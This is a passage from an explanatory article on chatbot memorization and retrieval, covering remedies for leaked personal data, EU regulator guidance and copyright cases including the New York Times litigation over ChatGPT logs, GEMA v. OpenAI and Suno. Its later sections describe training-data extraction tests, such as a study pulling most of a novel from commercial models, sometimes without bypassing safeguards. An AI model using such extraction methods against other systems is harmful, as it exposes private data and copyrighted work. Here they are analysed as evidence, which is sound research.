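The person affected may not care how a chatbot came by a phone number, as long as it stops giving it out. But the remedies work on different causes:

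| Cause | What should stop it | What wouldn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying from a prompt, file or stored note | Deleting that copy | Removing a web page; retraining |
| Fetching a live page | Removing the page; disabling search | Retraining |
| Fetching a stored copy of a page | Deleting the stored copy; disconnecting the index | Removing only the original page, as the Copilot cache case showed |
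| Memorization | Retraining without the text and its close variants | Removing the page after training; disabling search |
| Guessing or invention | Making the chatbot decline unless it has a reliable source | Deleting a training document |
| A software fault or stolen account | Fixing the fault or securing the account | Any change to the model |

Removing a web page that a model has memorized won't change the trained model, but it may still be worthwhile because it can keep the text out of future training runs. Guo reports that customer queries about generative AI rose by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand, at DeleteMe, a company that helps people remove personal data from the web. Some customers had asked a chatbot about themselves and received their real address or phone number. Others had received plausible but incorrect details about somebody else. Removal is reasonable to try for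 the first group, but there may be nothing on the web to remove for the second.

Search should be the first thing to disable, because this is easy to do and to reverse. It also shows whether search is causing the leak, and stops the leak if so. If Gray's number kept appearing with every live source disconnected, removing his web listing could not fully fix the problem. Retraining is far more expensive, and even a retrained model might guess an email address that follows an obvious pattern.

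An output filter can block a particular number whatever its source, so it is the most practical remedy for someone like Fernando. But it leaves any memorized copy in the weights, and the company has to keep the number on a list to block it.

A regulator deciding whether a model itself contains personal data needs evidence about the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Evidence that a chatbot fetched personal data from a website doesn't show that its model fails this test, though the company may still be held responsible for the disclosure.

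In February 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued more practical recommendations on handling individuals' requests about their personal data. It suggests that developers query a model with information the person supplies to find out what the model may have memorized about them. If a request requires changing the model, the CNIL favors retraining unless that would be disproportionate, in which case the developer can use measures such as output filters.

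The suggested questioning has the same confound that Luo and colleagues measured. If Ruth gives the model her name and employer and it produces her work email address, it may only have applied the agency's usual address pattern. The developer should ask the same questions about employees who joined after the training cutoff and about a few invented ones. If the model produces equally well-formed addresses for all of them, Ruth's address is not evidence that it memorized her data. If the model produces her mobile number without being given any part of it, and repeats the number with search disconnected, she has a much stronger case for retraining. She would still need to check whether the number was in her signature on the email that the tenant posted.

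## Reproduced copyrighted text in court

When a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article or a song, the copyright owner usually blames memorization. How much memorization matters in court depends on which act of copying the owner challenges. The developer copies the work when collecting it for training. Training may then encode another copy in the model's weights, and the chatbot may give a third to a user.

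### Acquisition, storage and output

One of these can happen without the others. For instance, Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, but Lemley and Cooper could not get the model to reproduce it.

A copyright owner who sues over how a company acquired a text may not need to show that its model reproduced the text. The authors who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot had output their books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, a defence in American law that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest publicly reported sum for a copyright claim against an AI company, according to PPC Land. An owner whose only evidence is a model's output has a weaker case, because the model may have learned the text from somebody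 else's copy.

For a claim that a model stores a work, it hardly matters which copy the model learned from. But the copyright owner has to rule out the prompt, retrieval and prediction as sources of the text, since none of them requires a copy in the weights. The claim also depends on how probable a passage has to be before a model counts as holding it. Suppose a model that had never trained on a distinctive 50-token passage would give it a probability of about 0.5 per token, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ for the whole passage. If the model in question gives the passage a probability of one in a million, that is a billion times what prediction explains, so the model has memorized it. A user who asked for the passage would still almost certainly not get it. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such probabilistic "copies", as Lemley and Cooper call them in their title, like a copy on a disk.

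A copyright claim about a model's output depends least on where the text came from. A chatbot that prints a whole article has copied it whether it memorized the article or just retrieved it, though the defences may differ. The main confound is the prompt, because a user who pastes in an article and gets it back has received only text they already had.

The US government supports OpenAI in the New York litigation. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary of the filing, the government also argues that courts should assess fair use one use at a time, and so should consider copying to train a model separately from what the product shows the public.

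### Counting reproductions in 20 million chats

The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft is now being heard together with suits by four other groups of publishers. Together, the plaintiffs name more than 10.8 million articles. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

The best-known number in the case is in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction. OpenAI also reports the rates that the publishers' experts found:

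| Expert for | Reported rate | Equivalent in 20 million chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

OpenAI describes these rates as similar, but they can't all be based on the same number of chats. One chat in 20 million is 0.000005%, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger set. PPC Land mentions a total of 108 million chats, which is the sum of the 20 million and two older sets of 78 million and 10 million. Each expert presumably also searched only for their own client's articles, so a small archive would produce a low rate.

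OpenAI does not say whether the 24 matches came from memorization or retrieval. It presents them in its argument about training and separately defends ChatGPT's web search, which it calls Browse. But the publishers say that the sample includes chats that used search, and OpenAI does not say, in describing the count, that its expert excluded those chats.

The length of the matches does little to show whether ChatGPT memorized the text or retrieved it. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports are 29 and 43 words. At the usual conversion, these are about 39 and 58 tokens, so only the longer one meets the 50-token minimum that researchers require for extraction. Retrieval could easily produce matches of either length. OpenAI says that ChatGPT limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer that uses Browse. It also says that in over 96% of the instances in which the publishers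 allege copying by Browse, ChatGPT received only a short extract from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and never requested the page. A 29-word match could come from such an extract.

Users also paste news articles into ChatGPT and ask it to proofread or shorten them. If the expert had counted the edited versions, he would probably have found some matches of hundreds of words in 20 million chats. He therefore probably excluded text that users had supplied, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

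OpenAI's description also doesn't explain how he handled quotations and syndicated copies. A senator's 29-word statement might appear in a Times article and fifty other newspapers, and chatbot output that repeated it would match all of them.

The two older sets of logs would make a cleaner test of memorization. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Because these logs predate the filter, it can't have hidden the worst cases. The publishers also say the sets contain no chats that used retrieval. If so, a long match in them can't have come from a web search.

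In their opening reports, the experts on both sides alleged 68 reproductions across the 108 million chats. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert thought the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. The expert's point concerns whether OpenAI concealed the source, but the reason the source was obvious would also help show whether the text came from memorization. ChatGPT had probably fetched the article if its answer linked to it, but the model might have memorized the article if the user had asked for it by name.

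A rate per chat also depends on what people use ChatGPT for, and most chats don't involve news. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) noted that the publishers and their expert expected relevant outputs in 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample. That is 200 to 1,200 chats, and 24 would be 2% to 12% of them. The comparison is rough, because the expert made the estimate before OpenAI produced the logs. Even a very low rate can mean many copies in a product this popular, since 0.00012% is 1,200 in every billion chats.

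### The dispute over deleted logs

The publishers dispute whether the 20 million chats are a fair sample. They first asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and settled for fewer after OpenAI objected to the cost. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over what it found. In January, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that Judge Stein had upheld an order to produce the whole sample. The ruling mattered for the count because whoever designs the search decides whether it will catch near-duplicates.

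On 9 July 2026 the publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They make four main allegations:

- OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, and continued after the court ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. More than a million of the chats chosen for the sample had gone by the time OpenAI produced it.
- OpenAI replaced those chats with others, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the resulting sample has too few chats that used retrieval.
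- OpenAI used an AI tool to black out 19 billion items in the logs, which the magistrate judge said made them unusable. A second version, produced a week before the deadline for collecting evidence, still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains.
- OpenAI told the court that it could not readily search its logs, although an internal effort called Project Giraffe had already collected 78 million chats and built tools for finding reproduced text.

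These are one side's claims, made in a heavily redacted filing, and the numbers don't quite agree. The deleted and faulty chats add up to about 9% of the sample, but elsewhere the publishers put the replacements at 10% and "over two million".

Replacing some of the chats probably didn't change the rate much. If 10% of the sample were replacements, and the missing originals were ten times as likely as other chats to contain a reproduced passage, the expert would have found about 46 instances in the original sample instead of 24, nearly double but still very few. A shortage of retrieval chats would affect the claims about Browse but would hardly affect those about memorization.

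Redactions could hide more matches. If the tool blacked out one name in the middle of a 30-word passage, it would leave runs of 14 and 15 words, and a search for 16-word runs would miss both. The sample is also weak evidence about the kinds of use it leaves out. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, along with billions of chats that users had deleted or told ChatGPT not to keep. People who ask a chatbot for a paywalled article may be more likely than others to delete the conversation, but this is a guess.

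The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want the court to find, and tell the jury, that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic grounding on and regurgitation of" their articles, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. A court can make such a finding to penalize a party for losing evidence, but the finding would not be evidence of what the lost chats contained. It also wouldn't separate retrieval from memorization, so it couldn't establish that any particular text came from the weights.

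OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on producing evidence. It also called its conduct routine and accused the publishers of mischaracterizing events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The dispute has delayed part of the main case, because the publishers are waiting for the court to decide it before seeking summary judgment against OpenAI over outputs.

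### Tests with 250 million prompts

Chat logs measure how often users receive reproduced text. To find out what the models can reproduce, both sides also tested them directly. All the results below are from OpenAI's account.

OpenAI's expert first asked about 710 of the publishers' articles, chosen at random, and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. The number of articles matters more than the number of outputs, because asking repeatedly about one article provides little evidence about the others. If 0.42% of all the articles were reproducible with his prompts, a random sample of 710 would include none of them about 5% of the time. His result is therefore compatible with about 45,000 reproducible articles among the 10.8 million.

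He then tried much harder to extract 19 articles, one from each of 19 outlets, with more than 9,400 prompts. ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of their content. That average could come from a little of every article, or from 44% of one and nothing from the other 18. The Times, which owns more than half of the articles in the case, would have contributed only one of the 19.

The experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, including on models that OpenAI has not released. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles and, where they obtained anything, an average of less than 4.4% of the article. For a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words, so the typical success was close to the 50-token minimum. But the Times alone asserts 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of that is about 157,000.

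These experts used OpenAI's API, which doesn't search the web when a request has no tools attached, so their study is probably better evidence about memorization than the chat logs. The study would be easier to judge if we knew how much of each article the prompts contained and how often the same prompts produced matches with articles published after the training cutoff. OpenAI's summary includes no comparison with these later articles.

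Filters complicate tests on ChatGPT itself. In a filing quoted by MediaPost, the publishers say that after they sued, OpenAI added blocks to make their articles harder to elicit. So ChatGPT reproducing little of their text now is weak evidence about what the model had memorized in 2023.

The prompts matter just as much for the examples the Times attached to its complaint. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) that OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 for the prompts and outputs behind those examples and for permission to question the consultant who worked on them. The prompts and outputs would help test OpenAI's earlier claim that the Times had used long excerpts in its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts.

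### The publishers' matching threshold

In their own motion, the Times and the Daily News group use two conditions to decide which articles OpenAI and Microsoft copied, and they ask for judgment only on articles that meet both, according to PPC Land. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The rule compares articles with copies that the defendants held, presumably in a dataset, and not with ChatGPT's answers.

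Here is an invented passage from a local newspaper:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool in Marlow Street after engineers found cracks beneath the deep end. Repairs would have taken most of the winter, and the town had already spent its budget on a library roof.

It has 42 words and therefore 40 three-word sequences, from "The council voted" to "a library roof". Changing one word in the middle of the text breaks the three sequences that contain it.

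| Copy in the dataset | Sequences that survive | Longest shared run | Meets both conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "old" becomes "outdoor"; "winter" becomes "spring" | 34 of 40 (85%) | 20 words | Yes |
| "Street" becomes "Road"; "most" becomes "much" | 34 of 40 (85%) | 15 words | No |
| "old", "engineers" and "winter" all change | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 13 words | No |
| First sentence only | 20 of 40 (50%) | 22 words | No |

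The first two copies differ from the original by the same number of words, but only one meets the test, because the changes fall in different places. The placement of changes matters less in a full-length article. A 1,000-word report could have 66 scattered words changed and still meet the 80% condition, and it would probably contain an unchanged run of 16 words.

Before comparing texts, the publishers remove quoted material and every character that isn't a letter. Shared quotations from a mayor, for example, would therefore not produce a match with a rival newspaper's report. Sentences that both newspapers had copied from a press release without quotation marks still could.

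Syndicated copies count, so a Times article would meet the test even if the dataset held only a copy from DNyuz. That is reasonable if the complaint is that OpenAI copied the article, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took it from the Times's site. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. A domain blocklist doesn't remove copies on other sites, so OpenAI could have filtered out the publishers' domains and still copied their articles.

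Ziff Davis uses looser measures for articles that changed between versions. The copy must contain at least 80% of the article's words, and the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number that appear in either, must be above 50%. If an article has 300 distinct words, the copy has 400 and they share 260, the copy contains 87% of the article's words and the Jaccard similarity is 260/440, or 59%. Neither measure depends on word order, which helps the test find revised versions of an article but also makes it more likely to match other reports of the same event.

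The 80% rule checks whether a dataset contained an article, so it is the wrong test for ChatGPT's answers. A model can reproduce a distinctive paragraph without reproducing the rest of the article. A 43-word passage from a 1,000-word article contains about 4% of the article's three-word sequences, so it would fail the test even if the model had memorized every word of it.

No summary-judgment ruling had appeared by late November 2026. PayAuthors noted in October that the court had not ruled, and a month later the list of orders in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* included no such ruling.

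### GEMA v. OpenAI and Suno

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to PPC Land, the court held that memorization fixes a work in the model's parameters and that this counts as reproduction under copyright law. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

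The evidence for memorization had unusually few confounds, because GEMA had excluded web search and its simple prompts did not supply the lyrics. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and said in its press release on the judgment that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

That is a good argument for a full set of lyrics, but songs repeat lines. Once a model has written a chorus, it can copy the later repeats from its context without having memorized anything more. If 80 words of a 240-word song are repeats, the match counts as only 160 words. That is still far too long for chance, but excluding repeats could matter for an output that contains only a few lines.

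Popular lyrics are on dozens of websites, so the matches can't show which site the model learned them from. GEMA didn't need to identify the site, because it claimed that the models contained the songs and reproduced them.

The same chamber ruled against Suno, which makes a music generator, on 31 July 2026. PPC Land reports that the chamber inferred memorization by comparing prompts with outputs and set a penalty of €250,000 per breach. The chamber also noted that Suno had known about memorization since Carlini's 2021 study. Knowing that models can memorize may affect a company's liability, but it isn't evidence that a model memorized a particular song. The comparison also has to allow for what the prompt supplied. If a user types in a song's lyrics, only the melody can be evidence of memorization.

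Courts disagree about whether a model stores copies of its training data. A week before the GEMA judgment, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, does not store copies of its training images. The two cases concerned different laws and different kinds of model. As of September 2026, no appeal court had ruled on whether a model that can reproduce a work contains it.

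### Whole books

The longest reproductions so far came from novels. In January 2026 Stanford researchers reported how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they had extracted from four commercial models. PPC Land gives the results:

| Model | Share of the book |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 4% |

The researchers did not need to bypass any safeguards to get the Gemini result. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the ends of chapters, so its 4% may reflect those refusals more than what it memorized. The longest unbroken match in the study was 9,070 words.

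A match of this length, about 12,000 tokens, rules out prediction. Even if a model that had never trained on the book could guess each token with 99.9% accuracy, it would get all 12,000 right only about six times in a million. The model could still have copied the text from its context, so the match is evidence of memorization only if the prompts did not contain the text and no search was running.

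Length is also fairly good evidence that the training data contained long stretches of the novel, not just quotations. It would take at least 91 quotations of 100 words each to cover 9,070 words, and they would have to overlap enough for the model to learn how each one continues into the next. Readers post the famous lines much more often than the sentences in between. Study sites could fill some of the gaps, but a complete copy is a simpler explanation.

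The developer didn't necessarily download a pirated file of *Harry Potter*. The text is on many websites, in whole or in part, and a developer could also have bought the book and scanned it. The researchers also extracted 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* from Claude. That book has been out of copyright in the United States since 2021, so anyone there can post it legally. Memorization was just as clear for *Gatsby* as for *Harry Potter*, but an American court would have no infringement to consider.

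A long output makes it easier to narrow down which edition the text came from, because 9,000 words may contain dozens of places where the British and American texts differ, along with any scanning errors the model learned.
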